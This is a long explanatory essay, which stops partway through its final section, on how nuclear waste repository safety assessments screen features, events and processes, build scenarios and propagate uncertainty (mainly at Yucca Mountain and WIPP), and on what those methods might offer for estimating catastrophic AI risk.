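# Using the methods of nuclear waste safety assessment to estimate long-term catastrophic risk from AI

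## What is a repository safety case, and why compare it with AI risk?

A geological repository is a facility hundreds of metres underground, built to isolate radioactive waste permanently. Before a regulator licenses one, its developer must argue that people will be safe from the waste, typically for between 10,000 and 1,000,000 years. Nobody can wait that long to test the claim, so since the 1970s engineers and earth scientists have developed methods for listing what could happen to a repository, assigning probabilities to those events and calculating their consequences.

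Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have a related difficulty, because the catastrophes that concern them have not happened and there is little data for estimating their probability. They have looked for a method mainly in nuclear reactor safety. Repository assessment also draws heavily on reactor safety, but its practitioners gave up part of the reactor method for reasons that are relevant to AI.

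### Why the argument must cover so long a period

Spent nuclear fuel, and the high-level waste left over from reprocessing it, stay hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) explains in *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) that safety after closure therefore must not depend on guards, monitoring or repairs, because later societies may lack the interest or means to maintain them. Many countries are considering archives and warning markers, but a developer may rely on these for a few centuries at most to keep people from drilling into the site. Protection has to come from the solid form of the waste, the engineered barriers around it, and the rock, which all work unattended.

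These barriers will eventually let some radioactive material escape. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not ask for complete and permanent containment. It considers this impracticable, and unnecessary because the hazard declines as the waste decays. A developer therefore has to estimate how much radioactive material will escape, when, and how it will affect people.

Regulators decide how far ahead a safety assessment must calculate, and their choices vary. *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste* (Swift, 2016) gives several examples. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which takes waste from the US weapons programme, the rules limit total releases over 10,000 years. Swedish assessments run to a million years, and Canada and Switzerland set limits with no end date. For Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government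 once planned to bury high-level waste, the first standard stopped at 10,000 years, and a court rejected it. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in performance assessment* (Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry, 2011) explains that the law obliged regulators to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which was to cover the whole period for which the site's geology would stay stable, about a million years.

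### The safety case and the assessment inside it

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The quantitative part of a repository safety case is the safety assessment, which Americans usually call a "performance assessment". The broader term "safety case" came into use as analysts began to add other kinds of support to their calculations. A safety case may include geological signs that a salt formation has stayed intact, the reasons behind the design, quality control records and a list of open questions. Its authors also state how confident they are. The NEA argues that several independent lines of evidence can make up for a weakness in any one.

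The developer revises the safety case over decades. An early version, written to help choose a site, can rely on generic assumptions about the rock. By the time the developer applies to start construction, the case needs measurements from the site. A regulator who is not persuaded can ask for more study or a different design. Before final closure, the operator can bring waste back to the surface if new findings undermine the case.

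Distinguishing a safety case from a safety assessment is also useful for AI, where several developers have adopted safety cases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) warns that people writing a safety case look for the minimum evidence that would credibly show a system to be safe, which they can find without exploring every route to harm. The paper calls for explicit risk models to supply evidence for the safety case, as the safety assessment does for a repository.

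### Four steps of an assessment

Swift, who worked on American assessments at Sandia National Laboratories, divides the work into four steps.

1. Analysts describe the system: the waste, the rock and the design of the facility.
2. They develop scenarios. A scenario is a described course of future events whose consequences they will calculate. Since they cannot analyse every possible future, they choose a small set that represents the range, often starting from a list of FEPs (features, events and processes that might affect how the repository performs).
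3. They build computer models of the physical processes in those scenarios, such as the corrosion of containers and the movement of groundwater.
4. They combine the models into one model of the whole system and calculate the quantity that the regulator has asked for.

The 1996 assessment of WIPP shows what the last two steps involve. One computer code simulated the flow of gas and brine through the repository and the surrounding salt. Two more estimated how much radioactive material would reach the surface if someone drilled into the repository, and another two modeled how contamination would move from the borehole through an aquifer above the salt. A final program combined the results for all the scenarios into a probability distribution, which the analysts compared with the legal limits. They had a detailed model for the concentration of radioactive material in the brine, but for most purposes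 they used a simplified one, because the whole chain of codes had to run hundreds or thousands of times. Swift finds some version of this compromise in every safety assessment.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat. Early results show which uncertainties affect the answer most, and so where to drill or experiment next. Swift cautions that a model can reveal sensitivity only to the uncertainties its builders included.

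### Three questions about risk, and a fourth

The definition of risk behind these assessments comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

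R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence". Suppose one activity has a one-in-ten chance of killing ten people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. Both have an expected toll of one death, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick drew a curve to keep the information that is lost in multiplication. They ordered the scenarios by severity and, for each level of damage, added up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad.

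Analysts can also ask the three questions about short periods. Environmental Protection's *Analysis Supports Continuing N.Y. Nuclear Waste Disposal Site* (2010) describes a study that applied them to a state-run disposal area in western New York. Its analysts considered five ways radioactive material might escape and concluded that a release giving anyone 100 millirem or more in a year was extremely unlikely over the next 30 years of operation.

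For Yucca Mountain, Helton and colleagues add a fourth question: how uncertain are the answers to the first three? They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about which chance events will happen, such as what number the next roll of a die will show. Epistemic uncertainty is about fixed quantities that are imperfectly known, such as the weight of a packed suitcase before anyone has weighed it.

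The Yucca Mountain analysts represented the two kinds of uncertainty with separate vectors. The first, **a**, describes a possible future by recording how many containers fail early and how many volcanic and seismic events occur, with the details of each. A chain of physical models then gives D(t|**a**), the dose that a person would receive in year *t* if that future came about. The second vector, **e**, contains fixed but poorly known quantities, such as how strongly the rock holds back a given element and the average rates of the chance events. Earthquakes therefore involve both aleatory uncertainty about whether one strikes in a given century and epistemic uncertainty about their long-run rate at the site.

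Further research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but analysts still cannot predict whether an earthquake will occur on a particular date in the far future. Swift adds that analysts can stop measuring once the assessment shows acceptable performance despite the remaining uncertainty.

### What the Yucca Mountain limits mean

Regulators limited the annual radiation dose from Yucca Mountain to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem from then until a million years have passed. One hundred millirem equal one millisievert, the unit used outside the United States. Environmental Protection puts background exposure at about 300 millirem a year, though it wrongly describes all of this as cosmic radiation. The repository may therefore add about a twentieth to background exposure under the earlier limit and about a third under the later one. Most national dose limits elsewhere are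 between 10 and 100 millirem a year.

Both limits protect a hypothetical person whom the regulations call the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". They apply to the mean projected dose, averaged over possible futures and uncertain inputs, so a repository can comply even if the dose exceeds 15 or 100 millirem in some simulated futures. The US Department of Energy, which applied for the licence, had to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits, rather than prove that the real dose would stay below them.

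### How repository analysts departed from reactor methods

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability and consequences of accidents by breaking them into steps. The landmark PRA is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

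An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. If a cooling pipe bursts, the emergency pumps either start or fail to start, the next safety system either works or fails, and each branch has its own probability. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces its possible causes. The pumps might fail because the main supply and the backup generator are both out, or because a valve has jammed. Analysts can work through these combinations to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened, using the failure rates of parts that have failed often.

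The method depends on knowing the parts and how they fail. Looking back on the field, Garrick called the 1975 study a breakthrough and named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick had already answered one form of this criticism by proposing a category for all the scenarios the analysts had not thought of, with a probability based on the evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list. They also pointed out that the alternatives to building a reactor have unlisted scenarios too. Their answer is strongest for a technology with a long operating record, because a few uneventful years provide little evidence about a system that is new or keeps changing.

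Repositories had no operating record when their analysts needed a method. *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, by Cranwell, Guzowski and colleagues at Sandia (1982), set out a procedure for selecting scenarios, which matured during the development of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). *Scenario Development in Safety Assessment*, by Kuhlman, Bartol and colleagues, gives two reasons why repository analysts wanted an alternative to event and fault trees: they were less sure of the initial state of a geological system than reactor engineers were of a plant, and the number of possible futures grew over such long periods. A reactor engineer has drawings of every pipe, whereas a geologist infers the state of a large volume of rock from a limited number of boreholes. Analysts therefore began with a broad list of features, events and processes (FEPs) and built scenarios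 from those that mattered.

The Yucca Mountain assessment kept PRA's probabilities and risk triplet but changed how analysts arrive at the scenarios. The problem of completeness remained because, as Swift accepts, nobody can formally prove that a set of scenarios covers every possible future. Analysts can, however, document each decision to include or exclude a FEP, so that a critic who suspects an omission can look up the decision and challenge the reasoning.

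### Where AI comes in

Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk of large-scale misuse or loss of control. In large-scale misuse, people use AI to carry out attacks, for example with computer code or biological weapons. In loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer stop or correct them. Jackson and colleagues choose nearly the same scope, and leave out matters such as job losses and biased algorithms. This scope is reasonable for the next few years but harder to defend over several decades, because slower social processes have time to take effect. For instance, institutions might come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer operate without it or oversee it.

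Work on AI risk has borrowed mainly from reactor PRA. Jackson and colleagues cite the Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration, and Touzet and colleagues show how event and fault trees could describe AI accidents and attacks. Some researchers have also built quantitative risk models. But Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system fails, which makes it a poor fit for general-purpose AI. People use such AI in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to notice.

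Kuhlman and colleagues give two reasons for the change of method at repositories, and both apply to AI. First, the initial state is uncertain. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit billions or trillions of numerical parameters to data, so they have no complete blueprint of how the resulting system works. Second, the range of possible futures is wide, since it depends on who uses the system and for what. These are good reasons to try the repository approach on AI, but they do not show that it would succeed. No published study appears to have applied the whole sequence to AI, from a screened list of FEPs to a single risk figure with its uncertainty.

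AI risk also differs greatly from repository risk. An attacker can study the defences and choose another route, whereas rock does not react to a safety assessment. Swift notes that repository assessments generally leave out deliberate sabotage and war, but an assessment of AI misuse would have to focus on deliberate attacks. AI analysts would also have less time, because developers replace their leading models within months, while repository analysts can spend decades refining the assessment of a single site.

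## How do repository analysts decide which futures to study?

Repository analysts build their scenarios from a long list of features, events and processes (FEPs). A well-documented example is in the *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report from the US Department of Energy's (DOE's) 2008 licence application.

DOE took its definitions of features, events and processes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to rule on the application. A feature is an object, structure or condition that could affect how the repository performs, such as a waste container. An event could affect performance but is short compared with the period under study, such as magma breaking into the tunnels. A process, such as corrosion, lasts for all or much of that period. The labels matter little because, as Swift notes, analysts have to evaluate a phenomenon whatever they call it.

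### Compiling the list

National programmes borrow from one another's lists. Sandia National Laboratories' *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* (2008) traces the Yucca Mountain list to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States each drew up its own. The NEA merged these into an international catalogue, which became the starting point for Yucca Mountain's.

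*Feature, Event, and Process Screening and Scenario Development for The Yucca Mountain* (Swift, Barr and colleagues, 1999) describes how the project team then added entries from its own earlier studies to a draft of the NEA catalogue. The team deleted nothing, because it wanted to show that it had considered everything. The result was repetitive. For example, the catalogue had a separate entry for meteorite impact from every programme that had contributed to it.

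The team then sorted the entries into "primary" FEPs, which would each get their own screening argument, and "secondary" FEPs, which either duplicated a primary one or fitted under it. They set aside entries that could not apply to the site, such as those specific to repositories in salt. They also recorded which primary FEP covered each secondary one, so that a reader could trace what happened to any entry in the original catalogue.

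| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Draft NEA catalogue | 1,261 |
| First Yucca Mountain list, November 1998 | 1,573 |
| Yucca Mountain database, 1999 | 1,737 |
| List for DOE's recommendation of the site | 328 |
| Preliminary list for the licence application, 2005 | 375 |
| Final list for the licence application, 2008 | 374 |

The list shrank from 1,737 entries to 328 because of this sorting, not because analysts dismissed some 1,400 hazards. The number of entries is a poor guide to thoroughness. Swift gives the example of colloids, tiny particles that can carry radioactive elements through groundwater. Analysts could write one entry for all colloids, or dozens divided by element and type of surroundings, and cover the same ground. Swift recommends the broadest entry that still allows a coherent technical discussion.

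For the last change in the table, the team removed an entry about magma and gas flowing through "magma bulkheads" because a design change had made it irrelevant. Sandia National Laboratories treated the list as permanently open. When someone proposed a new entry, for instance because of a new measurement or a different theory of how water moves through the rock, the team logged the proposal and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

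The team also checked the list for gaps in two ways. They drew up a second list independently, by dividing the functions of the repository into smaller and smaller parts, and compared it with the first. They also made a grid with 14 rows for the parts of the system, such as the containers and the rock below the tunnels, and 12 columns for the kinds of process and event that could act on them. An empty box could mean a gap, so the team had to show either that the combination made no physical sense or that an entry elsewhere already covered it.

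### The rules for leaving something out

Analysts include every entry in the models unless they can justify excluding it. In the United States, they may exclude an entry on any one of three grounds.

- **Probability.** The event has less than one chance in 100,000,000 of happening in a year.
- **Consequence.** Leaving the entry out would not significantly change the results.
- **Regulation.** The rules put the subject outside the assessment.

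The probability limit is easier to judge over the whole period of the assessment. If an event strikes at random with a constant average frequency of λ per year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

At the limit, λ is 10⁻⁸ per year. Over 10,000 years, λT is 0.0001 and the chance is about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Over a million years, λT is 0.01 and the chance is about 1%.

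The difference matters because DOE screened the entries against the first 10,000 years and then applied the same decisions to the rest of the million years. The NRC's proposed rule required DOE to consider earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and general corrosion in the later period, but DOE found that the entries it had already included covered them. An event with nearly a 1% chance of happening during the million years could therefore be missing from the assessment. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the event would do, which the probability test does not consider.

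Analysts can sometimes exclude an entry on consequence without calculating a dose. Swift and colleagues explain that it can be enough to show no effect on some earlier quantity, such as the concentration of radioactive material in water leaving the repository. For slow processes like erosion, analysts can take the fastest rates in the geological literature and show that even these would make no difference. They can also choose which test to apply first. For example, if the probability of a giant meteorite impact is already below the limit, they don't need to model its effect on the tunnels.

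Excluding entries on regulatory grounds removes some of the hardest questions. DOE had to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology would stay as they were when it applied for the licence, so it excluded the entry called "Social and institutional developments". Analysts listing hazards from AI could not make that assumption.

Some of DOE's exclusions are less clear-cut than the three grounds suggest. For certain entries, DOE thought the probability was extremely low but could not calculate it well enough to use the probability test. It instead made a qualitative argument that weighed probability and consequences together, and recorded the exclusion as "low consequence". DOE defends this as consistent with a definition of risk that weights doses by their probability, but the label can mislead readers into thinking the event would do little harm if it happened.

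DOE also excluded "Inadequate quality control and deviations from design" because it expected its management systems to keep construction and operation within the conditions it had analysed. It separately modelled some manufacturing and handling defects as early failures of the containers. But the exclusion relies on an assumption about how an organisation will behave, which geologists cannot test by studying the site.

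### One entry excluded and one kept

Criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, is an example of an exclusion. It would produce heat and additional radioactive material inside the repository. Sandia National Laboratories list four conditions that would all have to be met:

1. Corrosion or physical damage breaches the outer wall of a container.
2. Water is present, which slows the neutrons and so helps to sustain a reaction.
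3. The nuclear fuel becomes separated from the neutron-absorbing material packed with it, or the manufacturer used the wrong absorber.
4. Enough fissionable material is present in the container or accumulates outside it.

DOE evaluated the criticality entries individually and then together, because no single entry could start a chain reaction. It made assumptions that raised the estimated probability, but the total was still below one in 10,000 over 10,000 years, so DOE left criticality out. This reversed the team's provisional view. In 1999, Swift and colleagues had named three potentially important disruptive events: criticality, earthquakes and volcanic activity.

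The case for excluding criticality is stronger for the first 10,000 years than for the rest of the million years. DOE relied on the neutron absorbers and other safeguards to work for at least 10,000 years, and more containers will have corroded after that. If the probability of criticality rises with the number of corroded containers, the formula above, which assumes a constant rate, would understate that probability.

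DOE kept volcanic intrusion in its assessment. It defined the event as magma reaching the repository, because volcanic activity somewhere in the region would not be enough to harm the repository. A panel of experts estimated how often this would happen, and the mean was slightly above the limit of one in 100,000,000 per year. Because DOE compares the mean of the distribution with the limit, a minority of high estimates can keep an event in the assessment even when most of the distribution is below the limit.

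DOE kept the event in its assessment, so it then had to work out what the event would do. Sandia National Laboratories describe two possibilities. In one, a sheet of magma enters the tunnels and destroys the containers it reaches. Water seeping through the rock can then carry radioactive material down to the groundwater. In the other, a volcanic vent opens through the repository and the eruption scatters ash and waste over the land. Wind and water could then spread the contaminated ash further.

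DOE included volcanic intrusion when it calculated the dose that a person might receive, but not when it calculated contamination of the aquifer. The rules for the separate groundwater standard exclude "unlikely" events, which have a frequency below one in 100,000 per year, and volcanic intrusion falls well below that threshold.

### From entries to scenarios

The FEPs that survive screening affect one another, so analysts can miss a hazard by studying each one alone. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) reviews 14 assessments from nine countries and describes the tools for tracing these connections. In an influence diagram, analysts draw an arrow from each FEP to every other FEP that it affects. An interaction matrix holds the same information in a table, where the cell in row *i* and column *j* shows how FEP *i* influences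 FEP *j*.

Such diagrams can reveal feedback loops. In many designs, a layer of clay called the buffer surrounds each container. Groundwater makes the clay swell, which changes how easily water can pass through it and so alters the flow of groundwater. In two Swedish assessments, analysts matched the arrows in the diagram to the computer models that represented them. They could then see which interactions had no model and still had to be dealt with in some other way.

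DOE then divided the possible futures according to which events occurred in them, because it assumed that features and continuous processes were present in every future. Containers corrode, for example, whether or not there is an earthquake. Three classes of event remained after screening: earthquakes, volcanic activity, and the early failure of a container or of the shield that protects it from dripping water. Each class either occurs or does not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, including the one in which none of these events occurs. Every possible future belongs to exactly one of the eight, so their probabilities add up to one.

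Eight sets of futures would have required more calculation than DOE thought necessary, so it merged them into four scenario classes: nominal (no events), early failure, volcanic and seismic. The last three overlap, since a future with both an earthquake and a volcanic intrusion belongs to two of them. To add up their doses, DOE had to assume it could treat the effects of each kind of event separately.

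Other programmes use different names for similar groups. Kuhlman and colleagues call the expected course of events, with the repository working as designed, the base scenario. Alternative scenarios are plausible departures from it, such as a shaft seal that fails early or a different future climate. Analysts also study "what if" scenarios that are very unlikely or even impossible, such as several barriers failing early at the same time, to see how much the repository could withstand. These normally do not count towards the final result, so a repository can exceed the dose limit in one of them and still comply.

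Human intrusion does not fit neatly into any of these groups. US regulators told DOE to assume that people looking for groundwater with present-day methods would drill a single borehole into Yucca Mountain, and to assess the result against a separate limit. They did not ask DOE to estimate the probability of such drilling. Analysts call this a stylised scenario, meaning one fixed by rule because nobody can credibly estimate its probability.

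The DOE procedure works from the bottom up, assembling individual FEPs into futures. Analysts can also work from the top down, starting with the loss of a safety function (a job that some part of the repository has to do, such as containing the waste). For example, they might suppose that a container has failed early, without saying how, and calculate what follows.

Finnish and Swedish analysts have given these functions measurable targets. The clay buffer, for instance, should keep a density between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre and stay at or below 100 °C. Analysts can then search for any combination of circumstances that would push the clay outside these limits.

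The top-down approach can cover a cause that nobody has listed, because analysts assume the failure without having to explain it. Kuhlman and colleagues say its weakness is that people tend to start with the failures they already expect. Almost all national programmes combine the two approaches, often by building the base scenario from FEPs and the alternative scenarios from lost safety functions.

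### Can the list be complete?

Analysts cannot prove completeness, so they aim for "comprehensiveness". Tosoni and colleagues found that this word is clearer for FEPs than for scenarios. A comprehensive list of FEPs contains everything that would significantly influence the repository, although nobody can be certain that a list does. The word had no agreed meaning for scenarios. Most documents say only that analysts must examine all the "relevant" ones, without explaining whether relevance depends on probability, consequences or something else.

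In ten of the 14 assessments, experts chose a limited number of scenarios and argued that these were representative. In the other four, including those for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant and Yucca Mountain, analysts drew random samples of possible futures and tried to make the samples big enough. But even a large sample cannot make up for a missing feature, event or process, because the computer can only combine the ones analysts have given it.

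Tosoni and colleagues report that the Finnish nuclear regulator reviewed the scenarios for the planned repository at Olkiluoto and found that they were not fully comprehensive. The researchers propose a firmer definition, under which a set of scenarios is comprehensive if it covers every case in which some part of the repository misses its performance target.

Tosoni and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified container that gets thinner as the pressure on it increases. If some of its thickness remains at 40 megapascals, analysts don't need to test lower pressures. The definition would save analysts a lot of work, but Tosoni and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may be less predictable and that identifying all the targets may be hard. Their proposal also takes the list of FEPs as given.

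That list comes largely from expert workshops, which have known weaknesses. Specialists look first at what they know best, and people in a group may drop an idea to avoid disagreeing with others. Tosoni and colleagues recommend techniques for reducing these biases and suggest recording what share of the experts named each FEP.

DOE argues that its list is comprehensive partly by comparing it with others. When the NEA updated its catalogue in 2006, for example, DOE checked the entries from two newly added projects and found that its list already covered them all. This is reassuring, but the lists are not independent. The Yucca Mountain list grew out of the NEA catalogue, which grew out of national lists whose authors knew one another's work, so an omission in the early lists could have passed into all the later ones. The team's second list, derived from the repository's functions, is better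 evidence because its authors did not start from the catalogue, although they worked for the same project.

### Splitting an event into parts

Even with a complete list, an analyst could exclude a hazard from the assessment by dividing it into enough types. Suppose that damaging earthquakes strike a site once in a million years on average, which is 100 times the US limit. If an analyst divided them into 1,000 equally likely types by size and location, each type would have a frequency of one in a billion per year. All 1,000 types would fall below the limit, so the assessment would leave out damaging earthquakes altogether.

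Swift and colleagues warned in 1999 against dividing an event into so many narrow versions that each seems too unlikely to study. In their example, an analyst defines 10,000 different earthquakes, one for each year of the assessment. Tosoni and colleagues give a similar warning about scenarios and mention the "Paradox of the Lottery". Each ticket is almost certain to lose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that no ticket will win.

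The NRC groups related events into classes. Its regulations define an "event class" as "all possible specific initiating events that are caused by a common natural process", and give the full range of credible earthquakes at Yucca Mountain as an example. If analysts apply the probability limit to the whole class, they can't exclude it by splitting it into events that each fall below the limit. DOE extended the idea to events that share some other characteristic, and so assessed all forms of criticality together.

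Some splitting is legitimate. Meteorites as a single group can't be excluded on probability, because small ones are too common, or on consequence, because large ones would do too much damage. Swift and colleagues therefore suggest separating them by size, so that analysts can exclude the small ones because they have no effect and the large ones if they are rare enough. Unlike in the earthquake example, the two groups have different consequences and each needs its own argument.

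Event classes do not help with rare events that have nothing in common. Suppose 100 unrelated hazards each had a frequency of 0.9 in 100,000,000 per year. An analyst could properly exclude each one, yet by the formula above, the chance that at least one would occur is about 0.9% over 10,000 years and 59% over a million. A reviewer could check for this by adding the probabilities of the excluded entries, but only where analysts had estimated them. Under the US rules, analysts do not have to estimate a probability for anything they exclude on the grounds of consequence or regulation.

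## How does uncertainty in the inputs become a single risk figure?

After screening, DOE had a set of scenario classes for Yucca Mountain and a chain of models to work out what would happen in each. The regulations, however, set a limit on one number, the mean annual dose. To calculate it in the 2008 assessment, DOE averaged the dose over possible futures, and then over the properties of the site and the containers that it did not know precisely.

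### The parts of the calculation

Helton and colleagues divide the assessment into three parts. One is a probability space for future events, which is a set of possible outcomes together with a rule that assigns probabilities to groups of them. Each outcome is one complete future, **a**, and the groups are the scenario classes. The analysts chose distributions for the individual events, which together imply how likely any future is, rather than writing out the whole space. They modeled volcanic intrusions as a Poisson process, the constant-frequency model behind the screening formula. They modeled early container failures with a binomial distribution, which assumes that each container fails independently with the same small probability.

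Another part is the chain of models that gives the dose, D, in any future. Helton, Hansen and Sallaberry explain in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment* (one of several conference papers with that main title) that the dose is only one of at least several thousand results for each future, so analysts can examine in detail what happens in a single future. In one test, they supposed that magma entered the repository ten years after closure and damaged every container. About half of the neptunium that escaped the engineered barriers got through the dry rock below within 10,000 years. The rest stayed behind, mostly because it had diffused into the rock.

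The remaining part is a set of probability distributions for 392 inputs whose values are fixed but poorly known. These examples show the wide variety of inputs.

| Input | Range the analysts assumed |
|---|---|
| Frequency of volcanic intrusion | 0 to 7.76 in 10 million per year |
| Chance that a container has an undetected defect | Median of about 1 in 24,000, with a long upper tail |
| Stress at which the container wall begins to crack | 90% to 105% of the metal's yield strength, all values equally likely |
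| Porosity of the channels that carry groundwater through volcanic rock | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Amount of water seeping down from the surface | One of four scenarios |

Swift advises against treating design choices as uncertain inputs. The developer will choose the thickness of a container wall, unlike the porosity of the rock. If analysts sampled over several designs, an acceptable average would not show that each design was acceptable.

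### Averaging over events and then over inputs

The uncertain inputs fall into two groups. Some, such as the frequency of intrusions, affect how likely each future is. Call these **r**. Others, such as the porosity of the rock, affect the dose if that future comes about. Call these **m**. Together they make up the vector **e**. For one fixed set of inputs, the expected dose in year *t* is

D̄(t|**e**) = ∫ D(t|**a**, **m**) f(**a**|**r**) d**a**

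where f(**a**|**r**) is the probability density of future **a**. The integral covers every possible future and weights the dose in each by its probability.

This step averages over aleatory uncertainty, but the answer still depends on **e**, which nobody knows exactly. The analysts therefore average again, this time over the inputs:

D̄(t) = ∫ D̄(t|**e**) g(**e**) d**e**

Here g(**e**) is the probability density that the analysts assigned to the inputs. The result is the mean dose, which regulators compare with the limit. The analysts also calculated the median, which is the value Q(t) for which

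P[D̄(t|**e**) ≤ Q(t)] = 0.5

The expected dose is equally likely to be above or below this value, given what the analysts know about the inputs.

### An invented example

The two averages correspond to two loops in a computer program, one inside the other. The following example uses invented numbers to show how they work.

Suppose that only one kind of event can damage a repository. If it happens at any time in the first 10,000 years, a person living nearby will receive a dose of 1,000 millirem in year 10,000, and otherwise no dose. Experts are unsure how frequent the event is, so they assign probabilities to three possible frequencies.

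The outer loop picks a frequency. The inner loop simulates many futures with that frequency, records the dose in each and takes the average. The outer loop then moves on to the next frequency.

| Frequency of the event | Probability that this frequency is correct | Chance of an event in 10,000 years | Expected dose (millirem) | Contribution to the mean (millirem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million per year | 60% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.06 |
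| 1 in 10 million per year | 30% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 1 million per year | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1.00 |

The mean dose is 0.06 + 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.36 millirem. The highest frequency has a 10% chance of being correct, but it accounts for almost three-quarters of the mean. The median is 0.1 millirem, because the lowest frequency has a more than 50% chance of being correct.

Suppose that the experts revise the highest frequency to 1 in 100,000 per year and change nothing else. The chance of an event at that frequency rises to about 9.5%, and the mean dose rises to about 9.9 millirem, while the median stays at 0.1. A disagreement about the worst plausible case can therefore change the mean sevenfold without affecting the median. The same would happen in an AI risk model if a few experts gave a much higher probability of catastrophe than the rest.

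The dose in this example is always either zero or 1,000 millirem, so nobody receives the mean dose of 1.36 millirem. The mean combines probability with consequence, and it loses the information that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep by drawing a curve.

A single loop that picked a new frequency for every simulated future would give the same mean. But with two loops, analysts can see that the mean combines expected doses of 0.1, 1 and 10 millirem, and that better knowledge of the frequency would be valuable.

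### How 300 samples can cover 392 inputs

The real assessment had 392 uncertain inputs instead of one, and each run of the models took a lot of computing. DOE chose the values for its outer loop by Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that spreads the samples evenly over the range of each input.

1. Analysts divide the range of each input into 300 intervals of equal probability. For a bell-shaped distribution, the intervals are narrow in the middle and wide at the ends.
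2. They draw one value at random from each interval, which gives 300 values for every input.
3. They shuffle the values of each input and combine them into 300 sets. Each set has one value for each of the 392 inputs, and each value appears in only one set. If two inputs are related, the analysts arrange the shuffling to preserve the correlation.
4. They calculate the expected dose over time for each set, which produces 300 curves.
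5. For each year, they average the 300 doses to get the mean. They also put the doses in order to find the median and other percentiles.

With ordinary random sampling, each of the 300 intervals, including the highest, would have a 37% chance of receiving no sample. Latin hypercube sampling always draws a value from every interval, which is useful when the highest values of an input can dominate the mean.

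The sampling method does not guarantee that every combination of input values appears. Even if each input had only two possible values, 392 inputs would have about 10¹¹⁸ combinations. The method can still give a stable answer if a few inputs account for most of the variation, because 300 samples are enough to cover those few well.

Hansen, Brooks and colleagues, in *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, tested whether a sample size of 300 was enough. Using a nearly final version of the model, they compared three independent samples of 300 and found that the mean, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were similar across the three. DOE also compared samples of 300 and 1,000 for the case without disruptive events. These tests show that random variation between samples had little effect on the result. They could not show whether the models or the distributions were right, since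 every sample relied on the same ones.

### The inner loop and rare events

For each of the 300 sets of inputs, DOE also had to average over possible futures. Random sampling is inefficient when events are rare. At the lowest frequency in the invented example, only one in 10,000 simulated futures would include the event. Swift notes that analysts might need millions of simulations to get a stable average for something as unlikely as a volcanic intrusion.

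DOE therefore dealt with each kind of event separately. For intrusions, it used quadrature, a method of numerical integration in which analysts calculate results at selected points and add them up with suitable weights. For example, they could calculate the dose from an intrusion at several dates and weight each dose by the probability of an intrusion around that time, rather than relying on random sampling to produce intrusions.

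Ground motion over a million years was harder because a long series of earthquakes could strike a repository while its containers corroded. DOE therefore used Monte Carlo simulation in the inner loop as well. The resulting curves have spikes, which more samples would have smoothed out, but Hansen and colleagues found that the mean and median were stable.

Analysts can choose how much uncertainty to represent with scenarios and how much with sampling. Swift describes a study of Yucca Mountain by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, that represented all of it with weighted scenarios. At the other extreme, some of DOE's earlier assessments used a single scenario for the million-year calculation. Most assessments, including DOE's in 2008, fall in between, using a few scenarios for major events and Monte Carlo simulation for the uncertain physical processes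 in each.

### What drove the dose

If nothing disrupted the repository, the calculated dose for the first 20,000 years was zero. The entire mean dose in that period therefore came from early failures, volcanic activity and earthquakes. Most of it came from seismic ground motion, with a smaller contribution from volcanic intrusion and very little from anything else. Over a million years, ground motion and intrusion were still important, but ordinary corrosion also caused containers to fail.

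The analysts used sensitivity analysis to find which inputs caused the spread among the 300 curves. *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, by Sallaberry, Aragon and colleagues, describes three techniques. The simplest is a scatterplot with one dot for each sample, with an input's value on one axis and the result on the other.

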